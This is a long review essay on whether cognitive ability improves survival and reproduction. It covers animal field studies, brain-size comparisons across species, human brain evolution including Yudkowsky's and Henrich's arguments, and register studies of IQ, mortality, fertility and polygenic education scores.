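Birds that are better at solving problems can lay more eggs yet raise few or no extra young. Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, briefly took 468 great tits into captivity, gave them an unfamiliar problem to solve, and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved the problem laid larger clutches. They also foraged over smaller areas and had shorter working days, which suggests that they found food more efficiently. But solvers deserted their nests more often, which cancelled most or all of the advantage.

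The period over which researchers count offspring also matters. In New Zealand robins, males with better spatial memory produced more fledglings per nesting attempt, but according to Sol and colleagues, they did not produce more over the whole season.

Among southern pied babblers, group-living birds of the Kalahari, those that scored lower on cognitive tests raised more fledglings. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tested 38 babblers on three tasks and found a general factor that explained about 60% of the variation in scores. They had breeding records for 19 dominant birds, which produce nearly all the young. Among these, a general score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% fewer fledglings per year. Scores were not clearly linked to the number of young that reached independence at 90 days, which depended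 mainly on drought.

Soravia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between cognitive ability and reproduction. But older females scored lower and tended to produce more fledglings, so age could account for part of the relationship. Some of the broods also came before the tests, because the researchers tested the birds between 2018 and 2021 but used breeding records covering 14 years. Years of breeding may therefore have reduced the females' ability, rather than lower ability helping them breed.

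Australian magpies showed the opposite pattern. *Smarter through group living?* (Smulders, 2018) describes a study in which Ashton and colleagues gave four tests to 56 magpies from 14 groups and found that a common factor influenced all the scores. Females with higher general scores bred more successfully. Smulders asks whether the common factor is cognitive ability or just motivation. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* reports that scores were repeatable over two weeks, but a magpie that is always keen on food would also score consistently.

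Magpies in larger groups also scored higher. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the task did not explain the difference, which counts against motivation as the cause. However, living with more birds might both improve a female's learning and give her more help with her chicks, in which case her ability would predict her breeding success without causing it.

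*An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance* reports that male budgerigars with higher combined scores across several tests fledged more nestlings, but no single test score predicted how many they fledged. Striped mice showed the reverse, so it remains unclear whether selection usually acts on general or specific abilities. Madden and colleagues found that broad abilities such as problem-solving were more likely than narrow ones to be significantly related to fitness, but only 17 of their 211 relationships involved a general score.

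*Paternity analysis reveals sexual selection on cognitive performance in mosquitofish* (Vinogradov, Fox and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these problems. The researchers tested males' cognitive performance, put them in outdoor ponds with females for eight weeks, and then used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 2,430 offspring. Male mosquitofish do not care for their young, and the ponds had plenty of food and no predators, so differences in how many offspring males fathered came mostly from competition for mates and fertilisations. The researchers preregistered their analysis, and the study appeared too late for Madden and colleagues to include.

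The final analysis covered 92 males in 11 ponds. Only 40 of the males fathered offspring. On average, a male's share of the offspring correlated at 0.28 with his ability to find his way through a maze and at 0.27 with his inhibitory control after his first encounter with a transparent barrier. But males that spent longer trying to swim through the barrier at that first encounter also fathered more offspring, with a correlation of 0.35. Vinogradov and colleagues suggest that persistence may help when a male first meets a female, while restraint may help when he follows her for a long time. Associative learning (linking a cue to a reward) and reversal learning had no clear relationship with paternity. A combined score correlated with paternity at only 0.16, which was not significant.

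The analysis was preregistered, so the researchers are less likely to have searched for a favourable result. But plentiful food may have hidden some of the drawbacks of ability, as it may have in the wasp experiment.

### Why the overall link is weak

Noisy tests are certainly part of the explanation. An animal may fail a test because it is frightened, distracted or not hungry. *High temperatures are associated with reduced cognitive performance* found that babblers do worse in the heat. When Fichtel and colleagues retested small groups of lemurs, repeatability, which measures how consistent individual differences are between tests, ranged from 0.04 for opening lids to 0.59 for pulling in food. If a test has a repeatability of 0.25, a true slope of 0.16 per SD of ability appears as a slope of 0.08 per SD of test score. A researcher would then need about four times as many animals to detect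 it.

The proxies for fitness are also poor, especially those for breeding. None of the breeding measures that Madden and colleagues reviewed covered an animal's total contribution to later generations. The closest were counts of young that reached independence in a single year, although many of the species breed for several years. Sol and colleagues note that in female baboons, the length of the reproductive lifespan accounts for half of the variation in lifetime fitness. An ability that helped a baboon live longer could therefore greatly increase her lifetime fitness without changing how many young she raised in a given year. This may be why ability was related to survival more often than to breeding.

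Selection can also change with sex, season and habitat, as in the striped mice and chickadees. If good learners do better in droughts and worse in wet years, their average advantage over many years may be small, but a study of only two or three years, as most of these are, could find either an advantage or a disadvantage. Sol and colleagues add that the decisive events may be rare. A study of bird memory over three mild winters may miss the one winter in ten when memory determines which birds survive.

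Publication bias has the opposite effect. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the true link is even weaker than the published one. Sol and colleagues say studies with null or negative results are relatively rare, but most of the relationships Madden and colleagues counted were null. Both could be right if a typical study tests several relationships and becomes known for the one that was significant.

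Finally, many populations may already be close to the optimal level of ability, where small differences in ability barely affect fitness. Ability can also fail to predict fitness because every animal in the population can do what its environment demands. Sol and colleagues point out that such an ability may still be essential. If every bird in a wood remembers well enough to find food, differences in memory won't predict survival, but a bird with no memory would starve.

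This explanation is hard to test, because noisy scores and poor proxies would also produce mostly null results. Sol and colleagues expect the effects of ability to be easier to detect when animals enter a new environment, because selection has not yet adapted them to it. The released pheasants had entered a new environment, and ability did have a detectable effect, but in the opposite direction to what most biologists would have predicted. There are more positive results than negative ones, which suggests that some populations are still below the optimum. Another possible reason is that healthy animals both score better and live longer, though the lemur result held after Fichtel and colleagues allowed for body mass.

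### Whether the returns diminish

These findings don't establish the shape of the curve relating cognitive ability to survival and breeding. Madden and colleagues recorded whether each relationship was significant and whether it was positive or negative, which concerns only its slope. A positive slope could mean that every improvement in memory helps a chickadee equally, or that only the birds with the worst memories die in winter and improvements above that level make no difference.

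The analyses of lemurs, striped mice, babblers and mosquitofish did not include the squared term needed to test for curvature. Some also assumed a shape for the relationship. In the lemur model, for example, each additional SD of ability changes the risk of death by the same percentage. If that risk stays constant throughout life and a lemur of average ability can expect to live one more year, the model predicts 1.36 more years for a lemur one SD above average and 1.86 for a lemur two SDs above. The second SD adds more than the first, but the model would produce a convex curve from any positive effect of ability, so this is not evidence of increasing returns.

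Noise also shrinks the measured curvature more than the measured slope. With a repeatability of 0.25 and normally distributed scores, a true curvature of −0.16 appears as only −0.04, so a study would need about 16 times as many animals to detect it as it would without noise.

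## Whether larger-brained species do better, and the case of humans

Species differ in ability far more than individuals of one species do, so an effect too small to detect among a hundred chickadees might be visible across hundreds of species. But few species have taken the same cognitive tests, so biologists use brain size as a proxy for ability and compare it with lifespan, success at settling in new places, and extinction risk.

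### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

The cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes a benefit that makes up for the heavy demands of a large brain. It holds that large-brained animals can respond to new conditions with new behaviour, such as working out how to eat an unfamiliar food when the usual one runs out, and so have lower death rates.

If this is right, large-brained species should have lower death rates, do better when people release them in unfamiliar regions, have steadier populations in variable climates, and go extinct less often. The benefit should be smaller in stable environments, where a large brain needs just as much energy but has fewer problems to solve.

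### What relative brain size measures

A sperm whale's brain is several times heavier than a person's, mainly because the whale is so much larger. Lefebvre and Sol (2008) note that body size and differences between major groups of animals account for most of the variation in brain size. Biologists therefore usually use relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. They plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass, fit a straight line, and measure each species' distance from the line.

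Relative brain size varies little and is easy to get wrong. In Sol, Székely and colleagues' *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), brain and body mass correlate at 0.99, so body mass accounts for about 98% of the variation in brain mass, and relative brain size is the remainder. Suppose a bird's expected brain mass rises with the 0.6 power of its body mass. If a species' recorded weight is 10% too high, perhaps because someone weighed the birds before migration, its brain will seem about 6% too small for its body. For comparison, two generations of selective breeding produced a difference of only 9% between the guppy lines.

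Bird species with larger brains relative to their body size have more reported cases of new feeding behaviour. In *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009) trace this link mainly to new techniques for getting food, and much less to trying new foods.

Brain size is a worse guide to cognitive ability across distantly related groups than among closely related ones. Güntürkün (2024) points out in *Why birds are smart* that several kinds of birds do about as well as great apes on a range of cognitive tasks, and he questions whether brain size is a useful measure of processing capacity. Neuron density also differs between groups, and is higher in primates than in rodents.

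Relative brain size is most informative in comparisons between fairly closely related species, and even there it is a rough proxy for ability. Researchers can use it to test whether larger-brained species do better, but to test whether returns to ability diminish, they also need to know how much ability each extra gram of brain adds.

### Survival and life in new places

The evidence that larger-brained species survive better is fairly consistent. Sol and colleagues collected yearly adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, from the poles to the tropics, and found lower mortality in species with larger relative brains. The result held without the 40 species whose brain size they had estimated from close relatives. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found that maximum lifespan also rises with relative brain size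 across 384 species.

However, causation could run the other way. A species that already lives a long time, for instance because it has few predators, has more years to make up for the resources used in growing a large brain. *Slowly but Surely*, a comparison of primates, partly tests this. Large-brained primates start breeding later, so their young have to survive longer before they reproduce. More of these young still reach adulthood than those of smaller-brained primates, whereas fewer should if large brains gave no protection. Brain size has about twice as large an effect on their survival as body size.

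Introductions to new regions come closer to an experiment, because people choose where the animals go. Across 645 introductions of 195 bird species, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after accounting for the effort people put into each introduction. *Smart Moves* reports a similar pattern for amphibians and reptiles in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. The suggested reason is that scarce food makes a large brain harder to support there.

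Some tests find no advantage to larger brains. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that relative brain size did not predict which parrot species established breeding populations in the United States, while time since introduction did. The paper describes this analysis as cursory, and nearly all parrots have large brains for birds, so brain size could have varied too little among the species for an effect to show.

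Results for cities also conflict. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links larger brains to birds' recent spread into urban areas. But in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015) surveyed 93 sites in Oslo and 188 in the surrounding forest and farmland, and found that the birds common in the city were mostly those common just outside it. In studies that ignore the surrounding countryside, a species may therefore seem adaptable only because it is abundant.

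### Variable climates

In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) combined brain sizes for more than 1,200 species with satellite measurements of how much plant growth varies over time. Species in more variable environments tend to have larger relative brains. Their reconstruction of bird evolution fits the idea that brains became larger when species moved into seasonal regions. Later research by Botero and Fristoe, described in Birding Wire, found instead that species that already had large brains were more likely to move into these regions. Under both accounts, a large brain helps in a variable climate, but under the second, the climate does not explain why large brains evolved.

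Research on island birds has the same uncertainty about which came first. The review *How to behave when marooned* lists one study in which brain size did not predict which of 40 crow and raven species had colonised islands, and another in which island birds had larger brains than mainland birds across more than 1,900 species. Both findings could be correct if birds evolve larger brains after they reach islands.

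Large-brained birds also keep steadier populations when conditions vary, according to research summarised in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. But grouse, which have small brains, live all year in some of the same harsh places. They get through winter on tough, plentiful food such as buds and conifer needles, which requires good digestion more than flexible thinking. How much a species would gain from a larger brain therefore depends on its other means of survival.

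### Extinction

For mammals today, a large brain seems to raise the risk of extinction. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 species using their status on the Red List, an international ranking of extinction risk. The study used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a direct link between two traits from a link that runs through a third.

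Species with larger relative brains have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Long pregnancies and late weaning are associated with a higher risk of extinction. After the researchers controlled for these traits and for population density, brain size had no detectable effect of its own on extinction risk across mammals as a whole. Among the 94 primate species studied, however, larger brains were still associated with higher risk.

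Slow breeding can make a species especially vulnerable to hunting. If hunters kill 10% of a population every year, a species that can grow by 15% a year will survive, but one that can grow by only 8% will die out, even if its members are very good at finding food in a drought. In the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that long pregnancies and late weaning went with higher extinction risk. They found no such pattern in 40 species whose main threat was habitat loss, but only 11 of those were classified as threatened, so the test was weak.

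Birds show no similar increase in risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is because many bird mothers have help feeding their chicks, so a larger brain does not reduce the number of young.

Large brains seem to have protected mammals in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that the mammals that died out around the last ice age had smaller brains than surviving relatives of similar size. The biologist Eric Abelson studied fossil carnivores from the last 40 million years. For most of them, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, but for the largest tenth it made little difference (UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*). Among living mammals, however, he found that species with larger brains for their body size were at greater risk of extinction, especially if they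 were small (Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk*).

Abelson attributes the reversal to people changing what drives species extinct. Another possibility is that many species that coped badly with people are already extinct. The Red List comparison of 474 species includes no extinct ones, so it leaves out any small-brained mammals that people wiped out earlier. Whatever the reason, the advantage that larger brains gave mammals for millions of years did not carry over to threats from people.

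### How the human brain grew

Human brain size nearly quadrupled in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, according to DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021, *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*). Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, fitted straight-line segments to the same fossils and found that the rate of growth increased more than tenfold about 2.1 million years ago. Growth seems to have slowed about 1.3 million years ago, although the later rate is very uncertain.

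Human brain size had stopped increasing long before people began to farm. According to *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023), the average brain volume of *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago was 1,458 cubic centimetres (cc), with no upward or downward trend. During that time people spread across most of the world as hunters and gatherers. They later took up farming, built cities and transformed most of the planet's usable land.

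### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky reads this history as evidence that small improvements in brains can bring very large returns. He developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to forecast how artificial intelligence might improve, but its claims about evolution can be judged separately.

He first argues that if returns to selection had diminished sharply, each improvement in our ancestors' brains should have taken much longer than the last, perhaps ten times as long. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record. The human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the large difference in what the two species can do did not require a hundredfold increase in tissue. He thinks most of the difference comes from better brain organisation, since natural selection can enlarge an organ fairly quickly.

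The steady pace of change in our ancestors is limited evidence against diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thinks that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as they evolved. If so, steady progress could hide diminishing returns, just as a factory can increase its output steadily by hiring more workers each year, even as each new worker adds less. Skulls also show only brain volume, which Yudkowsky considers the less important part of the change.

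Yudkowsky's argument from energy is more precise. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If better thinking would add almost nothing to fitness, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that neither the fitness returns to better thinking nor the cognitive returns to larger brains were diminishing sharply.

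The word "sharply" matters here. In the earlier model of costs and benefits, halving the price of a unit of ability can raise or lower total spending on ability, depending on how fast returns diminish:

| How the benefit rises with ability | Best level of ability after the price halves | Total spending on ability |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root | Four times as high | Doubles |
| With the logarithm | Twice as high | Stays the same |
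| Not at all, past a threshold already reached | Stays the same | Halves |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but resource use rises only in the first. Brain growth is therefore evidence that our ancestors had not already passed a threshold, but it is compatible with diminishing returns that follow a square root.

Even that conclusion assumes that only the burden of a large brain changed, when the benefit of ability may have risen too. If each generation had more useful knowledge to learn from the last, good learners would have gained more from a large brain than their ancestors did. Brains could then have grown under logarithmic returns as well, and culture would be part of the cause.

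### The cultural account

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others argue that people owe most of their power to accumulated knowledge. No single person could invent a kayak, a bow and a way of making poisonous plants edible, but someone who learns all three from others can improve one of them slightly and pass the improvement on. On this view, a human alone is not much more capable than other apes, and our species stands out because large numbers of people learn accurately from each other.

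In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich described the process with a simple model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and one of them becomes the next generation's model. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person being copied, β is how much learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill rises in a large group, because somebody is likely to surpass the person being copied, but is lost in a small one. The two effects balance at N = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 1,700 people if α is eight times β.

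Each doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β, to the change per generation, so returns to population size diminish. But the improvements accumulate, so after a few hundred generations a group slightly above the balance point can be far ahead of one slightly below it.

Individual ability also affects the result. If people become slightly better learners, so that α is only seven times β, the balance point falls from 1,700 people to about 600. A modest change in brains could therefore turn a population that keeps losing its skills into one that accumulates them. Both accounts would then be partly right, because the change in brains would have had a very large effect, but only by taking our ancestors past the point where knowledge began to build up.

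Yudkowsky considers the objection that if most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold in the ability to share knowledge, we shouldn't expect the same gain from the next improvement in brains. He replies that communication can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that people are far past the threshold. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can still help.

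He concedes that the first small amount of sharing might matter more than all later improvements, and that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

A 1999 chess game suggests that numbers can be a poor substitute for individual ability. Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and strong young players advising them. According to Yudkowsky, the team played much better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months. The voters could share suggestions but not copy one another's skill. They also had only four months to learn as a group, whereas the cultural account is about knowledge that builds up over many generations.

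### Children, lost tools and the wait for farming

Researchers have compared young children with apes to test how much of the difference is present before a child has absorbed much culture. In a 2007 article in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a pointing hand, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

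The cultural account predicts this pattern, since the children were ahead mainly in the skills needed to learn from others. But two-year-olds still have many years of mental development to come, while many of the apes were older, so equal scores don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world. The experimenters were also human, which may have favoured the children on the social tasks.

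Tasmania's history suggests that technology can decline while cognitive ability stays the same. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Tasmanians once made bone tools but stopped long before Europeans arrived, and their toolkit was by then much simpler than that of mainland Australians. Henrich attributes this to the small number of people they could learn from, and a loss of brainpower is a much less likely explanation.

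Some archaeologists dispute his interpretation. People may give up a tool because they no longer need it, and a move to different food or clothing can look like a loss of skill. Tasmania is also a single case, so researchers can't use it to separate the effect of a small population from the effects of isolation or a changing climate.

People had brains of at least modern size for nearly 290,000 years before agriculture, which counts against any explanation based on brain size alone. Neanderthals had the same average volume (1,459 cc in the sample that *Human brains have shrunk* uses for comparison), and they died out. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks the brain's organisation matters more than its size, and skulls would not show a late improvement in organisation.

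A late genetic improvement in cognitive ability is an unlikely cause of farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began to farm independently within several thousand years of one another, although their ancestors had lived apart for much longer. The same useful mutation would have had to arise and spread in each place at about the same time. A warmer, steadier climate after the ice age and growing knowledge of plants are simpler explanations, and even a very able population could not have farmed without both.

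The evidence therefore favours the cultural account of the last 10,000 years. It is less decisive about the earlier step from apes to humans, when brains, language and learning from others changed together and probably reinforced each other. That step may have brought enormous returns, but the size of one gain can't show whether the next would be larger or smaller.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

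Human brains may even have shrunk while human power grew. DeSilva and colleagues analysed 987 skulls, from fossil apes to modern people, and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, which reduced the need for a large brain, which uses a lot of energy. They compared this with ants, in which some workers in complex colonies have evolved smaller brains.

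Villmoare and Grabowski objected that the skulls could not support that date. More than half of them, 578, came from the last 100 years of the series, and only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Farming and complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so their effects should not appear everywhere at once. When the two researchers averaged the modern human skulls within each century and repeated the analysis, they found no change in brain size over the last 300,000 years.

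In reply, *Human brains have shrunk* pointed out that averaging by century gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. The revised data replaced a large collection of poorly documented skulls and added skulls from the disputed period. Modern brains averaged 1,304 cc, about 150 cc less than those from more than 11,700 years ago. Two larger modern samples also had significantly lower averages than the older skulls. An earlier survey of about 14,000 skulls had found a decline of 100 to 150 cc, most of it in the last 3,000 years.

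The reply gives good evidence that brains shrank, but weaker evidence of when. It reports that skulls from the last 3,000 years are significantly smaller than all earlier ones. That would also be true if the decline had begun 10,000 years ago, because most of the recent skulls are modern and most of the earlier ones date from the ice age. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Published modern averages range from 1,308 to 1,392 cc, which would imply a decline of between 66 and 150 cc, and many samples contain too many Europeans or too many men.

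A smaller brain does not necessarily mean lower ability. Human bodies also became smaller over the same period, which would explain part of the decrease in brain size. If the correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability applied across time, a decrease of one standard deviation in brain size would correspond to a loss of about six IQ points. But people with larger brains may score higher partly because they were better nourished as children, and brains may have become more efficient as they shrank.

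By Yudkowsky's reasoning about energy, a shrinking brain would suggest that the fitness returns to more thinking, or the cognitive returns to more brain tissue, had levelled off. He allows that this may have happened in very recent evolution. The returns to human societies did not level off, since population and technology grew faster in these 10,000 years than ever before. What a population can do and how many children its cleverest members have can move in opposite directions.

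## Cognitive ability, survival and number of children in human populations

People who score higher on cognitive tests usually live longer, but whether they have more children depends on their sex, country and generation. National registers record births and deaths for whole populations, so studies of human survival and reproduction can include hundreds of thousands of people, while a study of wild animals may include only a hundred animals.

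### Test scores at 11 and survival to 79

On 4 June 1947, nearly every schoolchild in Scotland born in 1936 took a 45-minute intelligence test. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) followed 66,616 of them until 2015, by which time 25,460 had died. A score one standard deviation (SD) higher went with a 20% lower risk of dying at any given age. About 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth were alive at 79, compared with 65% of the highest-scoring fifth. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found a 24% lower risk per SD.

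Some earlier research had suggested that only low scorers die younger, which would mean that the risk of death stops falling above some threshold score. Čukić and colleagues tested this by dividing each sex into ten groups by score and comparing each group's risk of death with that of the lowest-scoring group.

| Tenth of test scores | Relative risk, men | Relative risk, women |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
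| Third | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Fifth | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sixth | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Eighth | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Highest | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Risk falls by 26% in men and 34% in women from the lowest tenth of ability to the fifth, and by 31% and 32% from the sixth to the highest. On a bell curve these two ranges span the same number of SDs, so in percentage terms the return to ability is about as large above the average as below it. In absolute terms it diminishes, especially for women, whose relative risk falls by 0.34 over the lower range and 0.19 over the upper. The same choice between percentages and amounts arose with income. The highest tenth contains everyone above an IQ of about 119, so the table can't show whether risk keeps falling among the exceptionally able.

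### Class, schooling and shared genes

Differences in family wealth seem to explain little of the link between children's test scores and how long they live. In *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017) compared 727 members of the 1936 generation with 1,580 of their younger siblings, who had taken the same test at about the same age. Each additional SD of IQ was associated with a 24% lower risk of death overall and a 21% lower risk when comparing siblings, who had the same parents and much the same home.

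Adult circumstances matter more. Čukić and colleagues report that adjusting for adult social position can weaken the link by up to 30%. But an able child is more likely to get a good education and a safe, well-paid job, so this adjustment may remove part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure. *Does IQ predict total and cardiovascular disease mortality*, which used data from the Vietnam Experience Study, raises this problem with its own results. Its estimates fell most after adjustment for all the factors together, including education, which had a correlation of 0.55 with mental ability. *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death* reports the reverse adjustment in Swedish men. Differences in early death between classes and between levels of education were 30 to 40% smaller after adjustment for IQ and psychosocial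 functioning.

Part of the explanation may be that more able people look after their health better. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) found that, among Scots born in 1936, childhood intelligence scores were associated with every major cause of death, but among cancers only with those related to smoking. Another possibility is that the same genes affect both the brain and the rest of the body. Čukić and colleagues cite a twin study that attributed 85 to 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. Comparing siblings doesn't rule this out, because full siblings share only about half of their genetic variation.

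These longer lives add little to fitness. About half of the 20-point gap in survival to age 79 arose after age 70, long after people stop having children. In a country where most people who reach 11 also reach middle age, differences in fitness come mainly from how many children people have.

### Swedish and Norwegian men

Sweden used to require young men to take an ability test before military service, usually between ages 18 and 20. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the results to birth records for 779,146 men, 97% of whom had taken the test. They counted nearly all the men's children at age 50 or later.

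Men in the lowest of nine score groups had 1.41 children on average, and men in every group above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89. This is close to a threshold curve, with the threshold at about average ability. A straight line fitted to the data rises by about 0.07 children per SD, a selection gradient of 0.04, but nearly all of the actual increase in number of children is below the median.

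The overall gradient was twice as steep between brothers, at about 0.08. Compared with brothers of median ability, men in the lowest group, below an IQ of about 76, had 0.56 fewer children, while men in the highest group, above about 126, had 0.09 more. The two groups are about equally far from the median, so ability made roughly six times as much difference below it as above it. Because these comparisons are between brothers, family background can't explain why low scorers had fewer children, and it seems to hide part of the difference.

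Childlessness is the main reason for the difference. About 20% of all the men had no children, and the proportion in the lowest-scoring group was roughly twice as high. Low scorers were more likely to have five or more children, but such families were too rare to make up for the childless men. Poor health may explain some of this. An illness or disability can lower a man's test score and also make it harder for him to find a partner, and comparing him with a healthy brother doesn't remove that effect.

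*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) found the same pattern among 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. The pattern remained stable even as the average number of children a man had by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5. If every child had inherited their father's exact score, the next generation's average would have been about half an IQ point higher. Bratsberg and Rogeberg offer this figure as a summary of the pattern, not a forecast, because children don't inherit scores in full and get half of their genes from their mothers.

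### Why most earlier studies found the opposite

For more than a century, most studies found that people with higher ability had fewer children. Some of those studies counted children too early. Among Swedish men who became fathers, the average age at first child was 27.6 in the lowest-scoring group and 31 in the highest-scoring group. Before the age of 30, the low scorers had about twice as many children as the highest scorers, so a study that stopped there would have found the opposite of the final result. Earlier studies also often recruited from secondary schools, which some of the least able children had already left, so they would have missed many of the men who never had a family.

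However, better data would not have made every earlier result positive. Most of the research is American, and it generally finds a steeper negative relationship between ability and number of children in women than in men. Neither Scandinavian study could include women, who rarely or never took the military tests. Education is only a rough guide to ability, but it gives some idea of what data on women might have shown. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women, and it lists studies from Norway, Finland, Sweden and the United States with similar results.

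The relationship has also changed over time. In many pre-industrial societies, people of higher status had more children. Kolk and Barclay tentatively suggest that the relationship became negative during the twentieth century because educated people were the first to want small families. They suggest it became positive again in Sweden once everyone else wanted small families too. Most people there now want two or three children, and men with more money and better marriage prospects are more likely to have them.

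*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) offers an economic explanation. Someone who earns more can afford more children, but also loses more income with each hour spent on childcare. Ability can therefore raise or lower family size, depending on which effect is larger. In the paper's model, the loss of income matters most to people on low incomes and to those who spend the most time looking after children. If women do most of the childcare, this would also help explain why the relationship between ability and number of children is more negative for them.

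### What a polygenic score measures

To find out whether these differences are changing a population genetically, researchers use polygenic scores. They take DNA from several hundred thousand people and look at points where people commonly differ. At each point, they estimate how much one more copy of a variant is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling. Anyone's score is then

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

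where each x is the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each w is the estimated association, after allowing for the fact that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, built a genetic score for education from about 620,000 points in the genome. They based the weights on 278,948 people from studies outside Iceland. Among Icelanders, the score explained 3.74% of the variation in schooling, a correlation of only 0.19. The strongest single variant explained 0.10%.

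A genetic score for education reflects more than intelligence, because a genetic variant can affect schooling through anything that keeps people in school, including patience and good health. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports a genetic correlation above 0.70 between education and general cognitive ability. At 0.70, they would share about half of their genetic variation. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score also captures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification, which could easily affect when people have children.

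Some variants also get a weight even though they don't affect the trait. Suppose people in the north of a country have better schools and, because their ancestors lived apart from those of southerners, carry certain variants more often. Those variants will be associated with education even if they have no effect on it. Geneticists call these ancestry differences population structure. They can also create a trend over time that is mistaken for natural selection, since migrants who replace an earlier population may have a different average score.

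### Recent selection in Iceland, Britain and the United States

Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, Kong and colleagues found that each additional SD of the education score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men, or about 3% and 2% of the average number of children. Women with higher scores tended to start having children later. When the researchers left out the 18% of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the relationship among women disappeared.

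Schooling explained only part of this. Among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores still tended to have fewer children. Men with more schooling tended to have slightly more children, but those with higher scores still tended to have fewer. Selection can therefore act in opposite directions on the variants and on education, and a positive relationship between ability and family size, like the one among Swedish men, wouldn't show which variants are becoming more common.

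Kong and colleagues estimate that the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 SD per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. In a smaller Icelandic sample, one SD of the score was associated with a difference of 3.8 IQ points, so the fall amounts to about 0.038 points per decade. They extrapolate to a fall of 0.30 points per decade by assuming that all genetic influences on education explain 30% of its variation, and that the unmeasured influences affect family size and IQ in the same way as the measured ones. Even the larger estimate is only a tenth of the rise in IQ scores that one meta-analysis found between 1932 and 1978, which was about 3 points per decade. Genes change too slowly to explain that rise, so a population's test scores can go up while genetic variants associated with education become rarer.

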